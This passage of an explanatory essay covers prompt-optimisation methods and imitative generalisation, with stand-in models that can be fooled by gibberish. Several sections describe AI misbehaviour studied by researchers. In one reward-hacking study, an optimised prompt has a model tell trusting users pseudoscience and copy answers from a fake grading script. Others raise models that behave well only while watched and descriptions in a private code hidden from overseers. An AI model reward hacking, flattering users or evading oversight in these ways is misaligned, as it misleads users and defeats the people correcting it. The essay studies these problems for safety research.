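When the budget runs out, GEPA outputs the prompts with the best average score on the separate set.

The choice in step 1 is less obvious than it looks. Suppose the pool has three prompts, with these invented scores:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
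|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.43 |

A greedy search would always rewrite Q and lose what makes P good at the first two tasks. GEPA drops R, which leads on no task, and chooses randomly between P and Q in proportion to the number of tasks each leads, so it picks P two-thirds of the time. In a comparison on four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, while always rewriting the best prompt raised it by 6.1. Local minima therefore remain a problem even when every candidate is fluent.

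A loss gradient is not available for such a system as a whole, because it can't pass through a search engine or a compiler. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights but learns only a score from each run. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with a widely used method of this kind, GRPO, on the open model Qwen3 8B. They also tested MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that puts worked examples into the prompt as well as instructions. The scores are out of 100:

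| Method | Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 42.3 | 27.3 | 45.2 |
| MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 20.0 | 47.8 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 38.0 | 48.9 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 32.0 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs of the system per task. GEPA used an average of 3,936, mostly to score candidates. GRPO did better only on competition mathematics. A prompt can easily tell a small model how to use a search engine properly but can't teach it much mathematics, which may explain the difference.

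The prompts support this explanation. For HotpotQA, the system searches once, summarises the results and searches again. The starting prompt for the second search was a single line that named the inputs and the output. GEPA's prompt contains instructions to look for what the first search missed and to avoid paraphrasing the original question. It includes an example in which the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should name the region. A person could learn the task from this prompt, which is not true of any string from GCG.

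Prompts that GEPA optimised on Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger OpenAI model, by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This transfer is unsurprising because both models can follow written advice, so shared quirks aren't needed to explain it.

### Does the criticism work like a gradient?

ProTeGi's comparison with gradient descent became popular, and later software extended it to whole systems, passing written feedback backwards from one component to the next. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the comparison explains how such methods behave. In the version they used, the language model describes how an answer should change to get a better evaluation, then how the prompt should change to get that answer, and finally writes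 the new prompt. This imitates the chain rule, which calculates a gradient by multiplying the slopes of successive steps.

The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three sets of problems: expert-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), puzzles about who is telling the truth (Web of Lies), and arithmetic with invented operations. Each run used 30 training questions, three at a time. In the "naive" runs, every new prompt replaced the old one. In the "validated" runs, the search generated three new prompts at each step and replaced the current one only if one of them did better on separate questions.

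Melcer and colleagues then changed parts of the procedure that ought to matter if the criticism works like a gradient:

| Change | What the comparison predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a new prompt in one step, without the chain | Lower accuracy | Significantly lower only on the truth puzzles, in naive runs |
| Give wrong answers as the correct ones | Much lower accuracy | No significant fall on any set |
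| Give no correct answers | Much lower accuracy | Significantly lower only on the truth puzzles, in naive runs |
| Go through the same 30 questions ten times | Overfitting | Training accuracy about the same as after the first time |

The most striking result is in the second row, where the search kept producing useful prompts even though the labels were wrong. After ten passes over the wrongly labelled questions, the prompts still didn't lead the model to the wrong labels. On GPQA, each wrong label was the option after the correct one, so a single sentence could have stated the rule. The search never found it, perhaps because the labels conflicted with the writer's knowledge of science, or because the pattern was hard to detect from three questions at a time. Gradient descent would have pushed the model towards the wrong answers from the first step, because it follows the labels whether or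 not they are plausible.

Melcer and colleagues think the search mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep the answer short enough for the length limit, and rarely anything learned from a particular question. Asking the language model to improve the prompt without any data also raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic, which fits this view. Feedback still gave higher accuracy on the arithmetic and the truth puzzles, so the training questions contributed something.

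Each naive variant had 30 runs, which gave a 79% chance of detecting a large difference, but smaller differences could easily have been missed. The validated variants had only five runs, which lowered that chance to 12%. ProTeGi and GEPA both test candidates before keeping them, so the evidence is weakest for the way people use these methods. All the main results also come from one model. The results still make it hard to regard the written criticism as an approximation to a gradient, though it can be a good source of candidates.

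A follow-up on the truth puzzles suggests that this is its main role. A search that wrote five prompts at each step and kept the best if it was an improvement did significantly better than a naive search, but the same search with one prompt per step did not. The benefit apparently came from having more chances to find a good prompt, as in APE.

Melcer and colleagues also tested one of their best prompts for the truth puzzles, which was very long, section by section. The section that mattered said that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers" and told the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely. That claim is false, because in some puzzles nobody can work out whether a character is lying. But such cases are uncommon, and the model answered "unknown" far too often, so discouraging that answer raised its accuracy.

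The false claim came from a mistake by a second language model, which graded the answers in this run in place of a fixed comparison with the correct ones. It judged that all three characters in one puzzle told the truth, when the status of one could not be determined. The writer then generalised this to all the puzzles. When the search used the correct answers directly, it usually produced milder and more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before answering "unknown", but the model still often gave up early.

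The prompt is readable. It is also faithful, because it makes the model avoid "unknown" as a reader would expect, but its claim about the puzzles is false. Selecting prompts by their effect on a model's accuracy favours prompts that correct that model's habits, and a false statement can do this better than a true one.

### Optimising a vector and then describing it

A method can also use a gradient for part of the work and a language model for the rest. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024) does this for statistical models that cluster texts, classify them or track a collection of texts over time. Each model has numerical parameters w and predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of a text, such as "is about an animal". If the predicates are fixed, fitting w is usually straightforward. In classification, for example, it amounts to logistic regression, a standard way to predict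 a label from a weighted sum.

The predicates are harder because they are made of words and the loss has no slope with respect to them. The method gets round this in four steps:

1. Replace each predicate with a free vector of length 1, in the same space as the embeddings of the texts. (An embedding here stands for a whole text, not a token.) Hold w fixed and adjust the vectors by gradient descent to lower the loss.
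2. Score each text by the dot product of its embedding with one of these vectors, and sort the texts by this score.
3. Show the sorted texts to a language model, and ask it for predicates that explain which kinds of text come late in the list.
4. Re-rank the suggestions, keep the best M, and use them to update the real predicate.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that we want to predict which headlines people share, and that gradient descent has found the vector (0.6, 0.8):

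| Headline | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Council approves new car park | (−0.5, −0.6) | −0.78 |
| Bank raises interest rates | (−0.8, 0.2) | −0.32 |
| Lost dog finds its way home | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.80 |
| Zoo welcomes baby panda | (0.9, 0.6) | 1.02 |
| Kitten rescued from drain | (0.7, 0.9) | 1.14 |

The score for the dog, for instance, is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.80. A language model given this list might suggest "is about an animal", "is good news" and "mentions a young animal". The first two separate the high scores from the low ones equally well. The third does so less well because it is false of the dog. Only more headlines, such as one about a dog attack, could show whether the vector matches "is about an animal" or "is good news".

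The gradient gives the language model information that it doesn't have in APE. Without that information, the model would have to guess which differences among thousands of texts matter for the loss. The vector orders the texts in a way that reflects the loss, so the model only has to describe the ordering.

This is also a better way to translate a vector than looking up the nearest token, because the order of the texts is part of what the vector does. The nearest token depends only on where the vector lies, and Khashabi and colleagues showed how little that can reveal about what it does. The order can still mislead, because the vector may follow a mixture of properties that no short phrase captures, and the language model will probably name the most obvious one. The last step at least puts real predicates back into the model, so the increase in loss from the translation can be measured.

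### Reward hacking in plain English

If the search has to write down everything it learns, people can read what it has learned. Biddulph and Carroll used this idea to study reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), they ran GEPA and reinforcement learning in three environments with deliberately flawed rewards:

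- **Hinted questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer. The reward was for following the hint if there was one, and otherwise for answering correctly.
- **Targeted sycophancy.** Simulated users asked about mistaken or speculative ideas, and the model could see notes about their earlier conversations. The reward was for agreeing with users who had followed AI advice uncritically and for correcting the sceptical ones.
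- **Word chains.** The model linked words through familiar phrases, as in "rock", "roll" and "dice", and then had to criticise its own chain. A language model that read the criticism set the reward, so admitting a weak link could lower it.

They then checked whether a person could discover the hack. For GEPA they looked for it in the optimised prompt, and for reinforcement learning in the reasoning the model wrote before answering. At similar rates of hacking, the prompts described the hack more consistently than the reasoning did in all three environments.

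One prompt for the sycophancy environment lays out a complete procedure. It instructs the model to check the notes for signs that the user consults professionals or verifies advice. If the user does, the model is to say that there is no scientific evidence for the idea. If the user acts on advice "without review", the model is to say that the idea is true and supported by hidden technology or "quantum" effects. The models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they treated trusting users differently.

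The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose environments where a model can hack without reasoning about it first. Hacks that need planning, such as those in programming tasks, are easier to see in the model's reasoning.

They next had a language model delete the instructions that described the hack. In general, the models then hacked less, scored lower on the flawed reward and did better at what the designers wanted, so the remaining text evidently included some useful advice. Removing a single strategy from the weights of a model trained by reinforcement learning would be much harder.

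Clutter made the prompts hard to read. The procedure for trusting and sceptical users came with instructions to put the first few words of most paragraphs in bold, avoid headings, and open with a greeting in a set form. Most of these instructions had no effect on the reward, and Biddulph and Carroll developed a method that automatically removes such parts. In their example, the shortened prompt contains little more than how to recognise the two kinds of user and what to tell each of them. The search itself did not select against the clutter because it did not lower the reward.

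Sometimes the deletions missed part of the cause. One remaining instruction told the model to use jargon such as "Neurological", "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and this alone tended to make it endorse users' beliefs with pseudoscience. In the environment with hints, some were fake programs that seemed to grade the answer. The sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy the answer from the program more often. Neither instruction mentions a hack, and although a careful reader might find them suspicious, as Biddulph and Carroll suggest, that reader probably wouldn't predict their full effect.

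The prompt may also leave out a hack because the model already does it without being told to. In an early version of the word chains, even before any optimisation, the model often skipped the self-criticism, so the researchers had to strengthen the original request before they could see whether the reward encouraged the hack.

### What the proposer would not write

Choosing the best of several fluent candidates keeps the result fluent for a simple reason. If the language model writes a string s with probability P(s) each time, and the search draws n candidates, then

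probability that s is the winner ≤ n × P(s),

because s can win only if the language model writes it at least once. This holds whatever the scores are. A five-token string as improbable as RLPrompt's average prompt for rewriting reviews has a probability of about 10⁻²⁷ under GPT-2, so even a search with a million candidates would return it with a probability of at most 10⁻²¹. A penalty in the objective gives no such guarantee, as GCG's results with a fluency term showed.

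The same limit applies to excellent prompts that the language model is unlikely to write. Suppose the best instruction for a task depends on a distinction nobody has a word for. A gradient search might find tokens that convey it to the model, while a language model will keep proposing descriptions of more familiar distinctions. In two of the three environments that Biddulph and Carroll tested, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, and they suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words. GEPA scored better than GRPO on five of six tasks, which shows that this disadvantage can be small, or at least smaller than the disadvantage of learning from scores alone.

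Showing the language model better evidence can reduce the performance lost by having it write the text. Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA example answers from a model already trained on the same task with reinforcement learning, and this closed part of the gap. The examples helped even when they left out that model's reasoning. As with the headlines, a numerical method finds something that works and a language model then tries to describe it.

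Rewriting over many rounds loosens the limit, because each round starts from the best text of the previous one. A series of fairly likely edits can lead to text that the language model would almost never have written at the start. The text may stay fluent throughout and still end up working in a way that nobody would guess.

Agrawal and colleagues produced an example on purpose by reversing GEPA's reward. They searched for additions to a prompt that would make a model do worse at competition mathematics. The prompt couldn't contradict the task and still had to contain everything needed to solve it. The resulting prompt mixed the original instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy over five attempts at each of 30 problems fell from 76% to 10%. In most cases, the model ended its response with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead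 of an answer. The original prompt contained the same instruction, so the trivia must have changed how the model read it.

Every sentence in that prompt is easy to understand, and a reader might expect the trivia to distract slightly at most. The search targeted a harmful effect, so the example doesn't show how often an ordinary search ends in text like this. But the leftover instructions about jargon and grading scripts came from searches that optimised only for reward, and they too had effects beyond their plain meaning.

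The guarantee of fluency also depends on not training the writer. Biddulph and Carroll expect prompts from methods like GEPA to stay legible unless someone specifically trains the writer to produce illegible ones. They also suggest using reinforcement learning to improve the writer, but RLPrompt trained its writer on the task reward alone, which led to gibberish. Training changes P(s) itself, so the bound still holds but no longer ensures fluency. Adding readability to the reward might prevent this, but it brings back the problem of choosing λ. Limiting how far the writer can move from its original probabilities might also work.

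## What this means for searching over readable hypotheses

Imitative generalisation is a proposal to search for written hypotheses that people can understand and use, so a search that returned gibberish would defeat its purpose. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in 2020 under the name "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* and calls it more of a research proposal than an algorithm. The methods in earlier sections score text by its effect on a language model, but this search would have to score text by how well people can understand and use it.

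### Using human judgement as the prior

In Barnes's example, every husky in a set of dog photos with breed labels happens to be on snow. A second set has no labels and includes some huskies on grass. A network trained on the first set might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. It might equally learn that a photo with many white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labelled photos, and nothing in the network's design is likely to favour the sensible one, so the network may mislabel huskies on grass.

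People who have never heard of huskies would still find the rule about the dog more plausible, because they know that breed names refer to animals and not to backgrounds. Imitative generalisation tries to make use of that knowledge. Let z be a set of written instructions for labelling the photos, x a photo and y its correct label. The search looks for the z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

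where the sum runs over the labelled photos. P(z) is the probability that people give to the instructions before seeing the labelled photos. P(y | x, z) is the probability that they give to the correct label when they look at the photo and assume that z is right.

This is the penalised objective for prompts with λ = 1 and the signs reversed, except that both probabilities now come from people. The human prior also penalises hypotheses that are fluent but implausible. A fluency penalty would probably have little effect on "If the bottom half is mostly white, the photo shows a husky", but people give it a low prior because they don't believe it.

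In outline, the procedure is:

1. Ask people how plausible various instructions are, and train a model to predict their judgements. Barnes suggests showing them two sets of instructions at a time, because it is easier to compare two than to name a probability.
2. Ask people how likely a label is for a given photo if the instructions are correct, and train a second model to predict these judgements.
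3. Search for the z with the highest total according to the two models.
4. Give this z to people, and have them use it to label a sample of the new photos.
5. Train a third model to imitate their labels, and run it on the rest of the new photos.

The models in steps 1 and 2 are the stand-in models. The third model learns from a random sample of the photos it will label, so it never has to generalise from snow to grass. People do that in step 4, using z.

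Barnes admits that the example is unrealistic, since people could study the labelled photos and write their own guide to the breeds. The method is meant for data too large or complicated for that. The longer-term aim is to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than people have. Developers can train such a system only on answers that people can judge, and it might learn to give the answers people would give even when it has better information.

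In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, Barnes describes two people arguing about a physics problem. One of them has learned from solving many problems that reasoning about energy gives the right answer more often than reasoning about forces, but has no argument for this beyond that experience. A good z would record what can be learned from the data about such questions, so that nobody has to go back through the data each time one comes up.

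She adds that z can include statements of uncertainty and is not meant to be a single best guess about the world. But *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review of the idea, argues that every concrete version so far amounts to finding the single most probable z. The search is therefore much like those in earlier sections and can fail in the same ways.

### Three difficulties with text

Barnes lists three difficulties with writing z as text. The text could be so long that nobody has time to read it, though she hopes AI assistance would help. For instance, two AI systems could debate what z implies for a particular photo, and a person would need to judge only the passages they cite. Long texts are also hard to optimise because there is no gradient. She thinks the biggest difficulty is that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words at any reasonable length.

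There is no gradient through a person, but the stand-ins are neural networks. If they take in z as tokens, a search can calculate a first-order estimate of the effect of every possible token swap, as GCG does. These estimates predict how a swap will change the stand-ins' scores, not how it will change people's opinions.

Barnes suggests having people write and revise hypotheses, then training a model to imitate them and using it to guide the search. This is close to letting a language model propose the text. It would keep the candidates readable but might miss a good hypothesis that no person would think to write.

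### How gibberish can win

Suppose that there are 20 labelled photos and the only question about each is whether it shows a husky. Here are invented scores for three candidates, in nats:

| Instructions | People: prior | People: likelihood | People: total | Stand-ins: prior | Stand-ins: likelihood | Stand-ins: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "White pixels" | −30 | −2 | −32 | −30 | −2 | −32 |
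| "Fluffy wolf-like dog" | −12 | −3 | −15 | −12 | −3 | −15 |
| Gibberish | −80 | −14 | −94 | −10 | −0.5 | −10.5 |

The rule about white pixels fits the photos slightly better than the description of the dog, but people find it much less plausible, so the description wins by 17 nats. (Data can outweigh this prior like any other. The pixel rule gains 1 nat for every 20 photos, so it would draw level at 360.)

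When people do the scoring, gibberish gets the lowest score on both terms. People have no reason to believe it, and it can't help them recognise a husky, so they guess. Guessing on 20 yes-or-no questions gives a log-likelihood of 20 × ln 0.5, or about −14. In a prompt search, the score depends on the text's effect on a language model, whereas here it depends on what people do with the text. Unreadable strings vastly outnumber readable ones, but that makes no difference because a person can't use any of them.

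So gibberish can score best only if something other than a person does the scoring. In practice, a person couldn't do it, because a typical GCG run tests about 128,000 strings. Someone who judged the plausibility of each string and applied it to 20 photos would have to make about 2.7 million judgements. At ten seconds each, that is nearly four years of full-time work to find instructions for recognising a single breed.

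The stand-ins are much faster, but they were trained on judgements about instructions that people might plausibly receive, so their scores for anything else are extrapolations. In the table, their scores match people's for both readable candidates but are off by 83.5 nats for the gibberish, which therefore beats the description of the dog, with a score of −10.5 against −15. This kind of error is plausible, since "Atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" got RoBERTa to sort film reviews correctly, and a similar string might get a stand-in to sort dogs.

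The stand-ins needn't be biased in favour of gibberish for this to happen, because the more candidates a search examines, the more the stand-ins' errors contribute to the highest score. Suppose they are right about gibberish on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 19 nats. Most gibberish then scores near −94. If the researchers checked 1,000 random strings, the highest score would be around −32, well below the good description's −15, and they might reasonably conclude that gibberish wouldn't outscore it. But the largest of 128,000 errors is typically about 4.4 standard deviations, or 84 nats, which raises one string's score to about −10. A search that follows the gradient would probably find even larger errors than random sampling does.

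Researchers know this problem from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of training language models on people's preferences. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict human judgements and then does the scoring in place of people. Pushing its score too far is called overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how to study this without human judges. A large "gold" reward model stands in for them, and a smaller reward model learns from its preferences. The training uses only the smaller model, and the gold model then scores the results. Optimising against the smaller model's score almost always raises that score, but doesn't always raise the gold score. Larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem without removing it.

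Using several reward models also helps, as the paper's title indicates. In the husky example, the search could train a few pairs of stand-ins separately and score each string by its lowest total from any pair. Gibberish that scored −10.5 with one pair and −70 with another would then lose. This protects less if the pairs make the same mistakes, which is quite possible because unreadable prompts often transfer between language models with similar training.

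### Retraining the stand-ins

Barnes's procedure remedies this by having people keep judging the current z during the search, while the stand-ins keep learning from those judgements. In the example, people would look at the winning gibberish and score it −80 and −14. After retraining, the stand-ins would presumably score it similarly, and "fluffy wolf-like dog" would return to the top unless the search found another string that the stand-ins overrated.

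The extra judgements take people little time here. Scoring one winner takes 21 judgements, or three and a half minutes at ten seconds each, so 1,000 rounds would take about 58 hours of judging. Every round also requires retraining the stand-ins and searching again, which could easily use more resources than the judging. The resources needed per round grow with the size of z. If people need to follow a long debate before they can say how plausible a hypothesis is, 1,000 rounds might be impractical.

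The number of rounds the search needs depends on what the stand-ins learn from each correction. If they learn only that one string is bad, the search moves to another, and it won't run out because there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If they learn that people can't use unreadable text, a few corrections could rule out nearly all of it. The second seems more likely, because gibberish is easy to recognise, and even a simple perplexity filter would catch most of it.

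To keep gibberish from winning, the stand-ins also only have to score it below −15, so they could overrate it by 78 nats without harm. A readable rival that people would score at −16 needs an error of little more than 1 nat to win. Retraining therefore probably does move the search on to other errors, but to smaller ones in text that looks reasonable. The result may be nearly as good as the best hypothesis, but nobody can tell by looking at it that an error helped it win.

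Evidence from RLHF is moderately encouraging. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examined the equivalent remedy, in which developers collect new feedback, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward model came closer to the true preferences, although the improvements in performance also got smaller. Restarting each round from the original language model was robust but limited what the optimisation could do, while runs from other starting points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. A search over text may well behave similarly, since one that has drifted into gibberish can rarely get back to readable text by changing a token at a time. Restarting each round from a readable hypothesis would therefore be sensible.

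Gibberish can waste effort during the search, but it is unlikely to get past step 4, where people have to use z to label photos. They can first try z on a few photos with known labels, and they would see at once if it was useless.

### Christiano's reason for expecting readable text

A reader suggested to Christiano that a large z might come to contain patterns that conveyed facts to the stand-in without looking much like human writing. Christiano answered that z will necessarily remain readable because its only function is to help a person make predictions, and that the stand-in will stay human-like because it predicts what a person would say.

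Christiano's argument would hold if people scored every z, for the reasons above. With a stand-in, it holds only if the stand-in is accurate about every z the search considers. He is right that the stand-in's own training doesn't reward storing facts about dogs, because it is trained to predict what people say, not the true labels. But the search chooses z to make the stand-in's predictions match the true labels, and a string that exploits an error in the stand-in does this just as well as a string that would help a person.

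Christiano did suggest a weaker condition, under which the stand-in needs to be accurate only in a small neighbourhood of the current z. How easy this is depends on how the search moves. Only about one token swap in a thousand keeps a short sentence readable, so the neighbourhood of a token-swap search is almost all gibberish, about which the stand-in has learned very little. If each step is instead an edit that a person or a language model might make, most of the neighbourhood is readable, and the stand-in's training can cover it much better. So his expectation seems reasonable for a search that imitates human revisions, but doubtful for one like GCG.

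### Judging a hypothesis that is too long to read

Everything so far assumes that people can say how plausible z is. *Notes on Learning the Prior* questions this for hypotheses of a useful size. Christiano imagined that z could grow into a library of facts and rules of thumb. A person can manage to use such a library for a single question, such as labelling a photo of a fluffy dog, because they need to look up only fluffy dogs. Estimating P(z) is harder because it concerns the entire library, and a person can consider only a little of it at a time.

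The most direct reading of P(z) is the probability that every statement in z is true. Suppose z has 1,000 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If the statements were either all true or all false, it would be 0.99. Even with each statement's probability fixed, P(z) therefore depends heavily on how the statements are related. A single statement that is certainly false makes P(z) zero.

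A tiny probability is fine in itself because the search only compares hypotheses. The natural log of 0.00004 is about −10, which is no worse than the log prior for "fluffy wolf-like dog". Small errors in the ratings are a bigger problem. If people rate each statement at 0.98 when they should say 0.99, the log prior falls by about 10 nats, and hardly anyone can reliably distinguish 98% from 99%.

If each statement depended on only a few others, people could judge z in small groups of statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* presents an argument against this from Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher. If people access z through a model that generates its statements, that model will usually have a smooth internal space, in which nearby points produce similar sentences. One point might give "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", the next might replace "large"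 with "big", and after many small steps the sentence might be about ripe tomatoes. Neighbouring sentences are almost equivalent, but the first and last are unrelated. The sequence has no natural dividing points, and a single sentence can have a huge number of close relatives. Researchers have produced sequences like this with a real model, and in some of them neighbouring sentences contradicted each other, which would make P(z) zero.

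Irving considered a more modest hope, that one could work out the probability of the whole from the probabilities of all small combinations, such as all pairs of statements. Taken literally, this fails even for a four-sided die. Compare these two sets of statements about one roll:

| Set | Statements | Probability of each pair | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/4 | 1/4 |
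| B | "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/4 | 0 |

In both sets, each statement has a probability of one half and each pair has a probability of one quarter, so looking only at single statements and pairs would not distinguish the sets. But the statements in set A are all true if the roll is 1, while those in set B can never all be true. In a debate about the plausibility of z, a dishonest debater could quote the pairs to support the wrong total. The judge would need either a rule that excludes such arguments or assurance that they always have a simple reply. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests studying which patterns of dependence cause the failure, but its author is unsure whether such details are worth pursuing at this stage.

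The search may only require a judgement of whether an edit makes z more or less plausible, not the full value of P(z). People can often make that judgement, provided the edit interacts with few other statements. If it interacts with thousands, judging the edit is as hard as estimating P(z) itself.

The review also raises a safety problem that would remain even with a perfect z. Training a model to imitate people's labels rewards it for answering as they would, but doesn't determine why it does so. It might have learned some other goal and give human-like answers only while that serves the goal. The final model learns from a random sample of the questions it will have to answer, which should make its behaviour more predictable. But in real use it might detect differences that the theory ignores, such as the date or signs that nobody can modify it any longer.

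### Readable instructions that work for the wrong reason

Suppose retraining has removed the gibberish, and the search compares "fluffy wolf-like dog" with "a hardy dog bred for the far north". People find the new candidate plausible and give it a prior of −11. They learn little from it about the dog's appearance, so their likelihood is −9 and the total is −20. The stand-ins give it the same prior but a likelihood of −2, because the words "far north" lead them to predict "husky" whenever there is snow in the photo. Their total is −13, which is higher than the −15 for "fluffy wolf-like dog".

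The sentence is clear and true, and a reader would take it for harmless background. Its effect on the stand-ins comes from an association with snow. As with Prompt Waywardness, the text's meaning is a poor guide to its effect, but here the input consists of ordinary tokens, not free vectors.

Something like this happens with real models. *If CLIP Could Talk* (2024) examined descriptions, written by a language model, that helped image classifiers more than generic phrases did, and counted how many contained no information about the thing in the photo. For dog breeds, the count was 1,528 out of 3,000 for CLIP, 1,902 for a model called EVA and 780 for one called ALIGN. If a stand-in for the husky task resembled these models, a high score would be weak evidence that the instructions describe a husky.

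Examples can have hidden effects too. Biddulph and Carroll found that a prompt containing examples of hacked answers could lead a model to hack the reward, even without an instruction to do so. A careful reader might notice such examples in a page of text, but would probably miss them in a very large collection.

Checking with people catches the error in this example, because they score the sentence at −20. It would not catch a cue that affects people the same way it affects the stand-ins. Someone who has read that huskies come from the far north may also lean towards "husky" when there is snow in the photo. This habit gives the right answer on every labelled photo, so the sentence would get a good likelihood from people as well as its good prior. The same people would hesitate over a husky on grass. Replacing the stand-ins with people removes the stand-ins' errors but leaves people's own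 errors in the objective.

In the interview with AXRP, Barnes mentions another readable hypothesis that would defeat the purpose, an instruction to copy the output of a large neural network. Anyone can follow it, and it gets excellent results on the labelled photos. But it brings back the original problem, because nobody knows whether the network recognises dogs or snow. If this instruction had a likelihood of −0.5, people would have to give it a prior below −14.5 for "fluffy wolf-like dog" to win. Barnes wants more than a penalty on such instructions. If the network contains structure that people could understand, she wants a hypothesis that reveals it to beat an instruction to trust the network, but she finds it unclear how to represent hypotheses so that this happens.

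### Knowledge that does not fit into words

A search could also fail without making any errors, because no text is good enough. Barnes points out that explaining how to recognise dog breeds is probably much harder than showing someone a few examples. People who check a written list of features may do worse than people who recognise the breed without knowing how. Diagrams could help with dogs, and people are very good at seeing, but they have no such advantage with proteins. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has learned a great deal from data, but Barnes expects that writing all of it out as text would be hopelessly inefficient and that readers would have no idea what was going on.

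A z that contains everything a network has learned might have to be about as large as the network. A network with 100 million parameters is small by current standards, but reading them at one per second would take more than three years without a break. A written explanation could be shorter if much of what the network has learned follows from a few principles, as the movements of the planets follow from the laws of physics, but nobody knows how often it does.

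This also limits how well the method can perform. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, the final model can only be as good as people who have access to z, and training it is far more complicated than fitting a network to the labelled data and using it directly. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy would need a strong reason to choose this method.

### A neural network with annotations

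Barnes instead lets z be a neural network together with written notes on what its parts do. A note might say that neuron 327 indicates dog ears and that the final neuron indicates a husky. The search adjusts the weights and the notes together. The prior is now how plausible people find the network with its notes, and the likelihood is how well they label the photos with access to both.

The weights have an ordinary gradient, so this part of z is much easier to optimise than text. The search can also start from a network that has already learned to recognise dogs. The notes can be fairly short, because they don't have to explain how each part of the network works. Barnes asks us to imagine a blind person labelling the photos. Written instructions alone would have to take that person through the image pixel by pixel, calculating where the edges are. With an annotated network, the person could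 run the parts labelled "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat" and reason from the results.

But the labels may be wrong. If the search attaches the label "husky" to a part of the network that detects snow, people who rely on that label will still classify every labelled photo correctly. Barnes hopes the prior will prevent this. Someone who looked at the structure would see a snow detector activating the husky detector with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, and reject it as implausible.

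This works if the snow detector has the label "snow". If the search labels it "thick white coat" instead, the structure looks sensible, because a thick white coat is a reasonable sign of a husky, and nothing in the labelled photos casts doubt on it. Barnes says in the interview that false labels, such as "pointy ears" on a boat detector, would lead people to wrong answers. That holds for this example because boats have nothing to do with the breeds in the photos, but a false label can go unnoticed if it names something that always occurs together with what the neuron detects.

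People could find that this label is wrong by looking at the unlabelled photos. They don't know the breeds, but they can see whether a dog has a thick white coat, and they would notice the neuron responding to a brown dog on snow. This check requires people to recognise the feature, so it would be of little use for a network that predicts protein shapes, where few features may correspond to anything people can see or name.

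The search also has far more freedom here than with text. It can change millions of weights without changing a note, so keeping the notes readable does little to restrict what the network does. If a stand-in scores how well the notes match the weights, the search can follow an exact gradient towards weights that score well but don't match the notes.

Barnes notes that imitative generalisation resembles microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In her summary, microscope AI would have developers train a network, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and let people apply that knowledge without using the network. Imitative generalisation would instead search directly for a form of the knowledge that people can understand. Both depend on such a form existing. Christiano later came to think that z would have to reflect the structure of an ordinary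 trained network, and Irving thought z would probably end up as the network's weights. *Notes on Learning the Prior* concludes that the proposal may then become a version of microscope AI, with the remaining work left to interpretability.

Some recent interpretability research resembles the search for good annotations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One describes a third model's internal activations in words, and the other reconstructs the activations from the description alone. The score is the similarity between the original activation and the reconstruction (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). The descriptions were not insightful at first, but became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

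This is a stricter test of a label than whether it helps people name the breed. If the description were "thick white coat" but the activation stood for snow, a model that interpreted the words literally would reconstruct the wrong activation. However, the two models learn together, so they could in principle develop a private code in which those words stand for snow. The descriptions read as plausible interpretations, which is encouraging because RLPrompt also trained a writer on a numerical reward and got gibberish. They could still be in a code that uses ordinary words.

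*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on this work, points out that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer they describe. It also reports specific examples in which editing a description and feeding the change back altered the model's output. That is better evidence than a description's plausibility, because it tests whether the description has the effect its meaning would suggest.

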